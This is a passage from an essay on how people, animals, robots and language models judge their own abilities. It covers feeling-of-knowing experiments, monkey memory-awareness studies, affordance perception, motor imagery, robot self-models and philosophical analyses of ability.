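If $q$ is 1%, a belief she last checked 20 years ago still has an 82% chance of being true. If $q$ is 10%, the chance is only 12%. Swimming is probably closer to the first case, and speaking a half-learned language closer to the second. A language model's description of itself could go out of date much faster if a round of training changes what the model can do but doesn't update the description.

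The reply also limits the use of a standing belief to tasks that a person has attempted before, or tasks very like them. If she has never tried to say the months backwards, she has no earlier result to update, and can at most rely on a broader belief, such as that she is good at this kind of thing.

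## Self-knowledge as a judgment from cues

Saying the months backwards may seem easy to someone who has never tried it. Psychologists have studied impressions like this mostly through memory questions. A person may be unable to name the tiny principality between France and Spain and still be sure that she would recognise the answer, "Andorra", if she saw it. This impression, called a feeling of knowing, resembles a forecast of ability because she is judging whether she could do something that she isn't doing at the moment.

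Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how far people can trust this feeling. People tried to recall the answers to a set of questions. For each answer they couldn't recall, they predicted whether they would recognise it, then tried to pick it out from several alternatives. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly accurate. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know*, reports that many later studies also found predictions that were better than chance but far from perfect.

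The natural explanation is that people can check whether an answer is in memory without retrieving it. Hart proposed that memory has a monitor that does this. Koriat compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lets a user check whether a file exists without opening it. On this view, when someone feels that she knows an answer but can't produce it, her monitor has detected the answer but her search for it is blocked. Hart thought a monitor would be useful because recall often fails temporarily. It would save people from searching for things they never learned and from relearning what they already know.

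Accurate predictions don't establish that people have this kind of direct access to their memories, which would let them tell that they know something without retrieving it. A person might instead predict whether she will recognize an answer from signs that usually go with knowing it, as a farmer predicts rain from the clouds.

The usual procedure can also give people a hint. Suppose someone can't decide whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and says Sydney. If the experimenter asks about feelings of knowing only after wrong answers, she can infer from the request that Sydney was wrong, and now be confident of picking Canberra. Koriat raises this objection to much of the earlier research.

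### Familiar questions

On the rival view, a person infers on the spot that she knows the answer. One sign she could use is how familiar the question looks, which psychologists call cue familiarity.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, showed people a series of arithmetic problems, some of them many times, and gave them less than a second to decide whether to retrieve each answer from memory or calculate it. The participants chose to retrieve more often when they had seen the numbers before, even if the problem now combined those numbers with a new operation.

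Suppose a person has practised 23 + 27 and sees 23 × 27 for the first time. The answer, 621, isn't in her memory, so a monitor that checked for it would find nothing. But the numbers look familiar, and she chooses to retrieve. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing is not just an early reading of the answer. (She might instead have glimpsed 50, the answer to the old problem, and taken it as a sign that she knew the new one. That would be an inference too, though from a different cue.)

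Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a more direct way to separate the two views. People studied word pairs in which the first word would later serve as a cue for the second, the target. They read some of the targets and had to generate others themselves, because generating a word makes it easier to remember. They had already seen half of the cues in a separate task, where they rated how pleasant words were.

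If people judge what they know by direct access to the target in memory, generating the target should strengthen the feeling of knowing, because the monitor has a stronger memory to detect. Rating the cue should make no difference. If people judge by cue familiarity instead, rating the cue should strengthen the feeling and generating the target should not. Two experiments supported the cue-familiarity account. Rating the cues strengthened the feeling of knowing without improving recall, while generating the targets improved recall without affecting the feeling.

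A defender of direct access can explain half of this result. People judged only the targets they had failed to recall. If generating a target made it easier to recall, the best-remembered targets dropped out of the comparison, and the rest may have been no stronger than those people had only read. But this doesn't explain why seeing the cue earlier made people feel that they knew the target.

The results of a third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, were less clear because seeing the answer earlier also raised the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe ran a fourth experiment to fix problems with the third, and still concluded overall that familiar cues, but not more retrievable targets, strengthen the feeling.

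### Whatever comes to mind

Koriat's own account, the accessibility account, is about what happens once a person starts to search her memory. Even if she doesn't find the answer, she may come up with its first letter, a similar name or something she once read on the subject. On this account, her feeling of knowing is stronger the more of these fragments she comes up with and the more easily they come. Its distinctive claim is that she has no direct way to check whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

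To test this, Koriat showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, the students named colours for 18 seconds to stop them rehearsing, then reported as many of the letters as they could remember. Each correct letter earned a point, but any wrong letter cancelled the string's points, which discouraged guessing. The students then estimated their chance, from 0 to 100, of picking out the string from a list of eight, and tried to do so. Koriat asked for this estimate after every string, so the students could not infer from the request whether they had recalled the letters correctly.

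| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (%) | 18 | 21 | 40 | 64 | 88 |
| Strings recognised (%) | 12 | 53 | 51 | 70 | 90 |

Forecasts rose with the number of letters, and success did too, though less evenly. For 28 of the 30 students, higher forecasts went with better recognition.

Direct access would explain this equally well. To separate the accounts, Koriat compared trials on which students had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. If students based their forecasts on detecting the right string in memory, reporting more wrong letters should not raise those forecasts. But forecasts were higher with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, while recognition was lower in 15 of 19. On two trials, students gave an average forecast of 90 after reporting four wrong letters, which were the string from the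 previous trial.

When students reported more wrong letters, they felt surer of the string but were no better at recognizing it. This is evidence against a monitor even though the sureness might have come first and made them willing to report more letters, because sureness that came from a monitor should have gone with better recognition. A second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, gave weaker support for the same conclusion. Wrong letters again went with higher forecasts, but this time they had almost no relation to recognition.

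Koriat argues that feelings of knowing can be accurate because most of what comes to mind is right. In the first experiment, 89% of the letters that students reported were correct, so the number they reported, right or wrong, was a good guide to how well they remembered the string. Students also had some sense of which letters were correct. When they reported all four, their forecasts averaged 89 if every letter was right and 82 if some were wrong. The second experiment suggests that they judged partly by speed, because accurate reports tended to come sooner and students gave higher forecasts after quick ones.

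Such an inference can be accurate even when it follows a crude rule. Suppose someone forecasts that she will answer a question correctly if anything comes to mind, and that she will fail if nothing does. Something comes to mind for 60 of 100 questions, and she later gives it as her answer. If 54 of the 60 answers are right, her forecasts have an AUROC of 0.93 and an overconfidence of 0.06. To an observer, she would seem able to inspect her memory. If only 20 are right, the AUROC falls to 0.75 and overconfidence rises to 0.40, although she has followed the same rule.

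On questions that mislead most people, people should therefore feel surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Koriat describes two of his earlier studies in which people matched pairs of English opposites with pairs from unrelated languages. In the first, people did better than chance, and they felt surer of their correct matches. In the second, he included many items on which people tended to prefer the wrong translation. On those items, the surer people felt, the more likely they were to be wrong.

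The people in these studies judged words they had presumably never learned, so a monitor would have had nothing to detect. The result shows that a convincing feeling of knowing can arise without a monitor, but not that people lack one for things they have learned. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested something closer to ordinary memory, using general-knowledge questions sorted by how readily they bring answers to mind and how many of those answers are right. He presented the results as further evidence for his account. A weak monitor could still contribute alongside the cues, but these experiments leave little for it to explain.

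### Familiar material in a new task

Cue familiarity and accessibility can both affect the same judgment. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first. If the question seems familiar enough, the person searches her memory, and what she finds also affects her feeling of knowing. For example, someone who has read a lot about Napoleon may briefly feel that she might know his grandmother's maiden name when asked for it, then lose that feeling when no name comes to mind.

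Familiarity and accessibility differ in how much of the task a person has to do before judging. She can judge by familiarity before she starts looking for the answer. Judging by accessibility depends on the first results of a search, and Koriat describes it as resting on a "mini-simulation" of retrieval. So familiarity is the clearest case of judging without performing, but it also gives her the least evidence about whether she will succeed.

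The wording of a question can easily mislead such a judgment. Suppose someone who knows the months in order is asked whether she can say them backwards. The material is familiar but the operation is not, much as when someone who has practised 23 + 27 sees 23 × 27. If she says yes because she knows the months well, she is relying on a cue that would be just as strong if the task were to say them forwards or in alphabetical order.

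With more than a second to think, she can notice the word "backwards" and allow for it. Koriat suggests that this kind of deliberate reasoning should be called a "judgment of knowing" rather than a "feeling of knowing", and that it may work in the same way as a prediction about anything else. Her prediction could still be poor, because she needs to know how much harder the reversal makes the task for her, and the question doesn't contain that information.

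### Monkeys that can decline a test

Animals can't describe a feeling of knowing, but researchers can see whether animals avoid tests they would fail. In a 1995 study, J. D. Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and get an easy one instead. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which it found hard to classify.

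Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, points out that the dolphin may simply have learned to press the third paddle when it heard certain tones. He distinguishes public cues, which an observer could use equally well, from private ones. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training and the child's age, and your friend can judge about as well as you. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to remember it, and nobody else can do that for you. (Language models raise the same problem, because a model may forecast failure on tasks that would look hard to anyone.)

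*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) describes an experiment in which two monkeys had to judge their memory before they saw the test. A monkey first saw an image on a touchscreen. After a delay, it could take a memory test or decline it. The test required it to find the image among others, and it got a favourite food for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. Declining always earned a less attractive food. On a third of the trials, Hampton removed the option to decline, so the monkey had to take the test whether or not it remembered the image.

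These forced tests make it possible to check what the choice depends on. Suppose that after a certain delay a monkey remembers the image half the time, and otherwise picks one of four images at random. Its accuracy on forced tests will be

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

If the monkey declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will be right on every test it chooses to take. If it declines half the tests at random, because it has learned that it often fails after long delays, it will still be right on only 62.5% of the rest. So if accuracy is higher on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same delay, the length of the delay can't explain the difference.

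Hampton found this pattern. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, reproduces data from one of the monkeys. The monkey declined more tests after longer delays and was more accurate on tests it had chosen than on forced ones, particularly when the delay was long. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys in later experiments also tended to decline tests when researchers had shown them no image to remember.

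The monkey chooses whether to take the test before the test images appear, which rules out two simpler explanations. If it could already see the images, it might hesitate between them and learn to decline whenever it hesitated. Or a strong urge to touch a familiar image might make it respond before it reached for the option to decline.

Public cues could still play a part. A noise or an itch might distract the monkey while it looks at the image, and it could learn to decline after such distractions without assessing its memory. Hampton recommends checking for learned signals by changing the test conditions, because a monkey that relied on those signals should do worse when they are gone. Templer and Hampton did this with six monkeys in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (2011). The monkeys were more accurate when they could decline tests, and Templer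 and Hampton took their behaviour across several such changes as robust evidence that monkeys are aware of their memories.

Crystal doubts that any of these results require the monkey to know something about its own memory. He and Allison Foote found a similar pattern in rats in 2007, but he changed his mind after J. D. Smith and colleagues published a simpler model the following year. In this model, the option to decline has a constant pull because it always brings some reward. The pull of taking the test depends on the strength of the memory, which fades with time, and the animal does whichever has the stronger pull. It therefore declines more often after a long delay, and the tests it takes are those for which its memory is strong. Crystal says the model also predicts what monkeys do when the delay is new to them or when there was no image to remember. Le Pelley's separate model, based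 on ordinary learning from rewards, can also reproduce Hampton's results.

Some researchers have responded by looking for faults in these particular models. Crystal thinks this misses the point, since the models only have to show that an animal could produce the results without metacognition. He would prefer researchers to spell out a model of metacognition in equal detail, then find an experiment for which it and the simpler models predict different results.

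His objection is a good one to the claim that monkeys have thoughts about their memory, but it matters less to whether a monkey's choice can predict its success. In the simpler model, the monkey still chooses before it sees the test, based on the strength of its own memory, which an observer couldn't see. It would be using private information about its chances of success, even if it didn't know it.

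The results also do not show how a monkey gets this information, and Hampton sketches three possibilities. The monkey may have an indicator that a memory is present, without access to its contents. This would be similar to the monitor Hart proposed, and to the signal researchers hope to find by applying probes to language models. The monkey may instead remember the occasion on which it saw the image. Or it may recall the image itself and judge by how vivid it is, which would mean doing the hardest part of the test before deciding whether to take it.

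## Self-knowledge from running part of the task

People may imagine a physical action before they decide whether to attempt it, much as a monkey might recall an image before accepting a memory test. Someone who wonders whether she can jump a stream can imagine the jump, picture her back foot landing in the water, and look for a bridge instead. On this view, a person or machine finds out what it can do by running a reduced version of the action. It might go through the whole action without moving, or do only the first part, and judge from the result.

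But she may not need to imagine anything. Perhaps the stream just looks too wide to jump, the way it looks brown. She would then be perceiving what she can do, without having carried out any part of the jump, even in her head.

### Seeing what one can climb

The psychologist James Gibson thought that people and animals directly perceive possibilities for action. He invented the word "affordance" for a possibility that the surroundings offer to a particular body. For example, an adult can sit on a flat, firm surface at knee height, but the same surface is too high for a small child.

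*The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes a 1984 study in which William Warren tested how people judge one affordance, whether they can climb a step. He asked a group of short people and a group of tall people to judge steps of different heights by eye. The critical height, which people judged climbable half the time, was greater for the tall group, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided each group's critical height by its leg length. In both groups, people judged a step climbable if it was lower than about 0.88 of their leg length.

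A woman with legs 75 cm long should therefore accept steps up to 0.88 × 75 = 66 cm, and one with legs 90 cm long, steps up to about 79 cm. Only the second woman could climb a 70 cm step.

Warren also had a formula for how high a person's legs should let her climb:

$$R_c = L + L_{\text{upper}} - L_{\text{lower}}$$

Here $R_c$ is the critical height, $L$ is the length of the whole leg, and $L_{\text{upper}}$ and $L_{\text{lower}}$ are the lengths of its upper and lower parts. When a climber stands on one leg, her hip is at height $L$. If she lifts the other thigh until it points straight up, that knee is at $L + L_{\text{upper}}$, and the foot hangs below it by $L_{\text{lower}}$. If the upper part makes up 44% of the leg and the lower part 56%, the foot reaches a height of 0.88$L$.

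So people's judgments agreed with what the geometry of their legs should allow. That is a weaker result than agreeing with what they can actually climb, because the formula leaves out strength and stiffness. The simple ratio doesn't work for older adults, and researchers had to add other bodily measures to account for their weaker legs. The boundary is also less definite than a single ratio suggests. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define it in very different ways, and that some define it as the most extreme case a person can manage, such as the narrowest doorway she can get through. Near the limit, a person will probably climb a step on some attempts and fail on others, so the best forecast would be a probability.

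It may seem mysterious that anyone could see the height of a step as a fraction of her own leg. Warren, in *Information is where you find it*, defends Gibson's answer, which is that for every property we can perceive, some pattern in the light (or sound, or pressure) specifies it. One of his examples is the horizon ratio. The horizon is always level with the viewer's eyes, so she can measure objects on the ground against her own eye height. Suppose she looks down from the horizon by an angle $\beta$ to see the bottom of a step and by a smaller angle $\alpha$ to see its top edge. If the step has height $h$ and her eyes are at height $E$, then

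$$\frac{h}{E} = \frac{\tan\beta - \tan\alpha}{\tan\beta}$$

Her distance from the step cancels out. If the two women have eye heights of 150 and 180 cm, each woman's legs are half her eye height, and the limit for both is a step 0.44 eye heights tall. They could use the same visual rule and reach different answers about the 70 cm step, without either remembering her leg length or imagining a climb.

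This differs from judging by cues. Warren reserves the word "information" for patterns that reliably go with a property in an animal's normal surroundings, whereas a cue only makes the property more likely. These patterns can be unreliable elsewhere. Some African fish sense objects by the distortions they cause in an electric field around the fish's body, and judge distance by a ratio that is the same for most objects at a given distance. A perfect metal sphere gives a different ratio, so a sphere 3 cm away seems as far off as a cube at 4.5 cm. The fish rarely make this error in rivers, where there are few metal spheres.

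A heavy rucksack raises a similar problem for people, because it makes a high step harder to climb without changing how the step looks. Gibson could reply that people perceive themselves along with their surroundings, and that the climber feels the weight on her back. But she has to combine that feeling with the sight of the step, and it is less obvious that some pattern specifies the result. If she has never climbed with a load, imagining the effort might help.

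Direct perception also works only when a person's surroundings contain information about whether they can do the task. People can see whether they can climb a step before they try, but they can't tell whether they can say the months backwards by looking around a room.

### Imagining the movement

Those who think people simulate their actions usually suppose that the brain contains forward models. A forward model is an internal predictor that takes the body's present state and a movement command and predicts the state that will follow. It would be useful even to someone who never imagined anything, because signals from the senses arrive too slowly to guide fast movements. To imagine a whole action, the brain could feed each prediction back in as the starting point for the next:

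$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the command and $f$ is the forward model. In a real movement, sensations can correct the prediction as it goes along. In an imagined one they can't, so small errors may add up. If the model overestimates each of ten strides by 2 cm, it will put the walker 20 cm too far forward at the end.

*Is there symmetry in motor imagery?* (Dahm and Rieger, 2016) defines motor imagery as mentally simulating a movement without carrying it out. Psychologists often study it with timing tests. *Quantifying the role of motor imagery in brain-machine interfaces* describes one in which people either clasp a hand five times or imagine the feeling of doing so, and say when they start and finish. If imagining a movement uses the same processes as making it, the two should take about the same time.

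Imagining a movement often takes about as long as performing it. In *Action Representation in Patients with Bilateral Vestibular Impairments*, this was true of healthy people on a drawing task and two walking tasks. In patients with damage to the balance organs in both ears, imagined and actual times matched for the drawing and one of the walks but differed for the other walk. A forward model (the brain's means of predicting the results of a movement) that no longer fitted the body could explain this, if that walk depended more on the lost sense of balance.

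Illness can also slow imagined movements along with real ones. According to *Motor imagery has a priming effect on motor execution*, healthy people took an average of 4.28 seconds to make four cycles of an arm movement and 4.40 seconds to imagine them. People with multiple sclerosis took 6.32 seconds to make them and 5.96 to imagine them. The disease added about 2 seconds to the real movement and about 1.6 to the imagined one, so the patients' imagined movements reflected most of the slowing but not all of it.

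These patients had presumably lived with their slowness for some time, however, and might know how long their arms take. A patient could imagine the movement only vaguely, wait about six seconds, and say "finished", relying on a standing belief about her speed without simulating anything. Evidence that doesn't depend on timing helps a little here. *Imagined Self-Motion Differs from Perceived Self-Motion* cites findings that heart rate and breathing rise when people imagine moving, and waiting six seconds would be unlikely to make the heart beat faster. It also cites findings that imagined and real movements produce similar patterns of brain activity, although it notes that the use of brain imaging here has its critics.

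Dahm and Rieger point out that imagined and real movements sometimes differ, and that it is unclear which factors that affect real movement also affect imagined movement. This matters for self-assessment because a person most needs a forecast when something has changed, such as a new load or a fresh injury, and that is when her forward model is least likely to be right. Some of the paralysed patients who overrate themselves may do so because their forward model is outdated.

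Also, none of these experiments asked people to predict whether they would succeed. Someone might imagine a jump at the right speed and still picture herself landing safely every time. Timing people's judgments could show whether they simulate in order to judge. If people have to imagine a climb in real time before they can say whether they could manage it, they should take longer to judge long climbs than short ones. But most people could say at once whether they could climb 300 stairs, so they must be imagining a few stairs and extrapolating, or doing something else.

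### A robot that worked out its own shape

With a robot, researchers can build the simulation themselves and see exactly what it contributes. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that began without knowing how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It learned its shape by repeating a cycle:

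1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
2. Its program generates 15 simulated bodies, with limbs of different arrangements, and adjusts them to find ones that would have tilted in the same way.
3. The program searches for a new movement on which the simulated bodies disagree most about what will happen.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the simulated bodies to fit the result.

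The third step saves a lot of moving about. Suppose two simulated bodies fit the results so far, one with a long left leg and one with a short left leg. If the robot lifts its right leg and both predict a tilt of 5 degrees, it will learn nothing about the left leg by doing so. If it pushes up on the left leg and one predicts 2 degrees while the other predicts 14, a single movement will probably settle the matter. (The numbers are invented.)

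After 16 movements, the program kept the most accurate simulated body and used it to test ways of walking. The real robot then used the best one. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the cycle from its old model, adjusting only the sizes of the limbs. The adjusted model had a shorter leg, and the robot found a different way to walk.

The robot inferred the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for two versions that chose their movements at random. After the damage, its estimates of the shortened leg's length were off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. The leg was 9.7 cm long. The walking tests used the most successful of the 30 runs, so they show what a good self-model can do, rather than a typical one. Even then, the distances the robot walked differed from the predicted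 ones, probably in part because friction is hard to predict.

To pick the most successful run, the researchers chose the one in which the robot's simulated bodies agreed most with one another. The robot can't compare its model with its true shape, but it can check how far these simulated bodies disagree. Across the 30 runs, more disagreement tended to go with more error, with a rank correlation of 0.43, so the robot had a rough sign of how far to trust its own model.

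Each run needed about 260,000 simulations but only 16 real movements. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots would have tried to recover from damage by making hundreds of thousands of movements, and that a planetary rover doing this might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

### Newer self-models

Later robots have learned self-models from cameras and put them to more uses. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a legged robot that learns its self-model from a camera on its own body. Before each move, the robot runs 100 possible commands through its self-model and picks the one with the best predicted result. If the movement then differs from the prediction, the robot can infer that something is broken.

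In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023; journal version February 2025) had a robot arm learn its shape from video of its own random movements. The arm then used this model to trace a spiral and avoid obstacles. When the researchers replaced a part with a bent one, the model's predictions no longer matched the video, and retraining on new images corrected them. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) points out that the method relied on clean images against a white background, and tests a way to adapt it to cluttered scenes.

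A robot that works among others must also tell which body is its own. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by having a humanoid robot match its joint angles to the bodies in view, since only its own body should move as its joints do. The robot picked the right body out of two more than 99.5% of the time, even when the other was an identical robot in simulation. General-purpose models did little better than chance with the same images and joint angles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 63% when the other body was human and 59% when it was a robot.

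The humanoid then learned a three-dimensional model of its body and used it to plan. It touched a small lamp, or came close enough to light it, in 44 of 50 attempts. When the lamp was behind a board with a round hole, the robot succeeded in 10 of 14 settings. But its model predicts only where its body will be, and leaves out gravity and contact. The robot needed external support when the researchers had it copy a person's whole-body movements. If asked whether it could stand on one leg, such a robot might find a posture with one foot off the floor and wrongly conclude that it could.

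These rates measure how often the robot's actions succeeded, not how accurately it could forecast success. To measure self-assessment, the researchers would have to ask the robot before each reach how likely it was to light the lamp, and check whether it gave lower chances to the six attempts that failed. A self-model makes such forecasts possible, since the robot could use it to report, for instance, that no posture brings its hand near the lamp. It might still not have predicted those six failures, because they may have had causes that its model leaves out.

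A self-model is most useful when a robot is damaged. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, distinguish robots that model the damage from robots that only search for a new behaviour that works. The second kind might learn to limp well, but it would have no obvious basis for predicting whether it could climb a stair. Their robot is a soft wrist that uses a self-model to estimate the forces on it from how it bends. Cutting, melting or gluing its parts changes these forces.

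With up to three injuries in 54 possible places, a part could be damaged in about 26,000 ways. The researchers gave the wrist predictors for different kinds of damage instead of trying to teach it every combination. After a new injury, it calculated the weighted mixture of predictors that best fitted a few seconds of measurements, which cut its prediction error by 90%. It still needed a reference, such as a force sensor or an object of known weight.

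The wrist had to act after the injury before it could predict well again. Similarly, the walking robots in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) infer which limbs they have lost from motion-sensor data recorded while they walk with their old gait. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) observes that a robot can't inspect its body from outside, and that the model its controller uses may no longer be accurate. A self-model can therefore go out of date like any standing belief, but a robot that keeps comparing its predictions with results can at least detect this.

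These robots store some information between tasks, but not a list of what they can do. Bongard's robot, for example, stored a model of its own shape and used it to work out whether and how it could walk. This is close to the intermediate views of knowledge.

### Whether simulating is performing

A robot that tries out a walk on a simulated body has not walked. It is still in the same place, has used almost no energy, and can't have fallen over. Likewise, someone who imagines jumping a stream is still on the near bank, however well she simulates the jump.

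In mental arithmetic, by contrast, simulating the task means doing it. Suppose someone wants to know whether she can work out 23 × 27 in her head, so she imagines doing it. She multiplies 23 by 20 to get 460, then 23 by 7 to get 161, and adds them to get 621. She has now done the sum, except perhaps for saying the answer aloud. The same is true of language models that solve a problem when asked only whether they can solve it.

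I think the difference is whether the simulation produces the result the task is meant to achieve. An imagined jump doesn't get anyone to the other side, but an accurate simulation of a sum contains the answer. Many tasks have parts of both kinds. A pianist who runs through a piece in her head has performed the part that depends on memory but not the part that depends on her fingers, so she has good evidence of whether she remembers the notes and poor evidence of whether she can play them fast enough.

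Someone could object that she needn't simulate the whole sum. That is true, but a partial run of a mental task is still partial performance, and it leaves her to guess the rest. Take the woman who begins reciting the months backwards. Suppose she has no idea at the start how reliable she is, so that every chance of getting a month right seems equally likely to her, and she treats all the months as equally hard. After $n$ correct months, her chance of getting the next $m$ right as well is

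$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After four months, with eight to go, this is 5/13, or about 38%. After eight months it is 69%, and she becomes nearly certain only when she has done nearly all of the task. She would really start out with a better opinion of herself than this assumes, so her chances would be higher throughout.

A person can simulate a sum in another way, though, without doing it. Just as a forward model of walking predicts what will happen to the walker, she could predict what will happen to her when she thinks. Asked to multiply two six-digit numbers in her head, she can foresee that she will have to hold several long rows of digits in memory and that she will lose them. This simulation doesn't give her the answer, so it isn't a performance of the sum. It does require her to know something about her own memory, and it will help least with a sum that she might just manage.

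## Whether ability can be predicted more cheaply than by trying

Someone can foresee in a second or two that she can't multiply two six-digit numbers in her head, whereas trying would take her many minutes. Mathematical results going back to the 1930s show that no method can settle every question about ability this quickly, but they leave plenty of room for quick forecasts about particular kinds of task. Before we can say what these results rule out, we need to know what ability is, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to be able to do something.

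### Knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is an ability, made up of dispositions to act in certain ways in certain conditions, rather than knowledge of facts. A woman who knows how to swim is disposed to stay afloat if she falls into a lake. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, the woman knows that a particular way of moving is a way for her to swim.

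If Ryle is right, someone who wonders whether she knows how to swim has to predict what she would do in the water, whereas on Stanley and Williamson's view it seems she only has to recall a fact. Knowing such a fact may not be enough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a learner whose instructor points to a swimmer and tells her, truly, that this is a way she could swim too. The learner might still drown even though she believes the instructor.

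Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view usually reply that she knows the fact in the wrong way. She has to represent the movements practically, not just as something she has watched. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already execute. On this version, anyone who knows how to swim is able to swim, but feeling that one knows how is not a reliable way to predict ability, because a person can easily mistake a vivid memory of someone else's movements for a practical grasp of them. The people who watched a moonwalk 20 times seem to have done something like this. So on either view, predicting whether someone can swim requires predicting what would happen in the water.

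Ryle also argued that people can't consider a fact before everything they do intelligently. Considering a fact is something one can do well or badly, so it would need an earlier act of considering, and so on forever. Critics reply that people often use what they know without considering it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically. Self-assessment would lead to the same regress if it had to come before every task, because forecasting one's own performance is also a task, and people often fail at it. At some point a person has to act, or make a forecast, without first checking that she can.

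### Success if it tried

Many philosophers have thought that statements about what someone can do contain an implicit "if". According to the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the most prominent theory of its kind, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This fits most everyday cases. It also suits forecasting, because it turns a question about ability into one about what would happen if the person tried.

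Keith Lehrer gave the standard counterexample in 1968. He imagined being so repelled by small red sweets, perhaps because they reminded him of drops of blood, that he was unable to touch one. If he chose to take one, he would. But he can't choose to, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true.

The analysis also has trouble with a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet we would still say that she can sink putts like that. A defender can answer by distinguishing general from specific ability. The golfer has the general ability to sink easy putts, just as a trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court. Specific ability is about whether the golfer is in a position to sink this putt now. A forecast is usually about a specific attempt, and one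 miss doesn't refute a forecast of a 90% chance of success.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They count a model as able to do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions it tries to answer. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each word of the output.

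A model "tries" to do a task, in their thin sense, if aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing this by changing the input. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we write "plus" instead of the symbol. A model told to output 57 whatever we ask will get 23 + 34 right, but it would also give 57 for 24 + 34, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

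Separating trying from succeeding helps describe models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think that such training usually leaves a model able to write hate speech, for example, but makes it much less likely to try. They admit that their definition has a problem if the training works perfectly. If no prompt could get a model to try, the model would be like Lehrer with the sweets.

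A model might therefore correctly forecast both that it would succeed if it tried and that it won't produce the text. Anyone who asks for a forecast needs to say which of these they want. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, trying once may not settle whether a model is able, because a model that fails with one prompt might succeed reliably with another, and nobody can test every prompt.

### One right answer in five

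Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of five attempts. We would say it can do the task if we require only one correct answer, but not if we require a majority. Both verdicts are based on the same five answers and differ only in how many must be correct.

Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right on each attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct answer in five is

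$$1-(1-p)^5$$

and the chance of a majority is the chance of getting three, four or five right.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Any of five correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 94% |

A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt might forecast a 67% chance of success. That forecast would be correct under the first rule and 61 percentage points too high under the second. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask for a forecast of $p$, which they can convert to either rule, or else to state the rule in the question.

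Some researchers build a rule of this kind into their definition of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them. Tasks with a probability of practically zero count as out of reach, and tasks above a threshold, set to exclude lucky guesses, count as reliably solvable. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions. A single failure is therefore weak evidence, because ambiguous wording or an error in parsing the answer might have caused it.

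Without some such requirement, almost anything would be able to do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. Given enough attempts, it would produce a correct proof of any theorem that has one. In one sense, then, it can prove the theorem, just as someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this simple kind of ability with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result.

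### A safe and a list of codes

A person can also lack control because she doesn't know which action will work. Suppose Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Schwarz points out in *Ability and Possibility* that it seems false to say she can open it, even though she is physically able to dial the right numbers.

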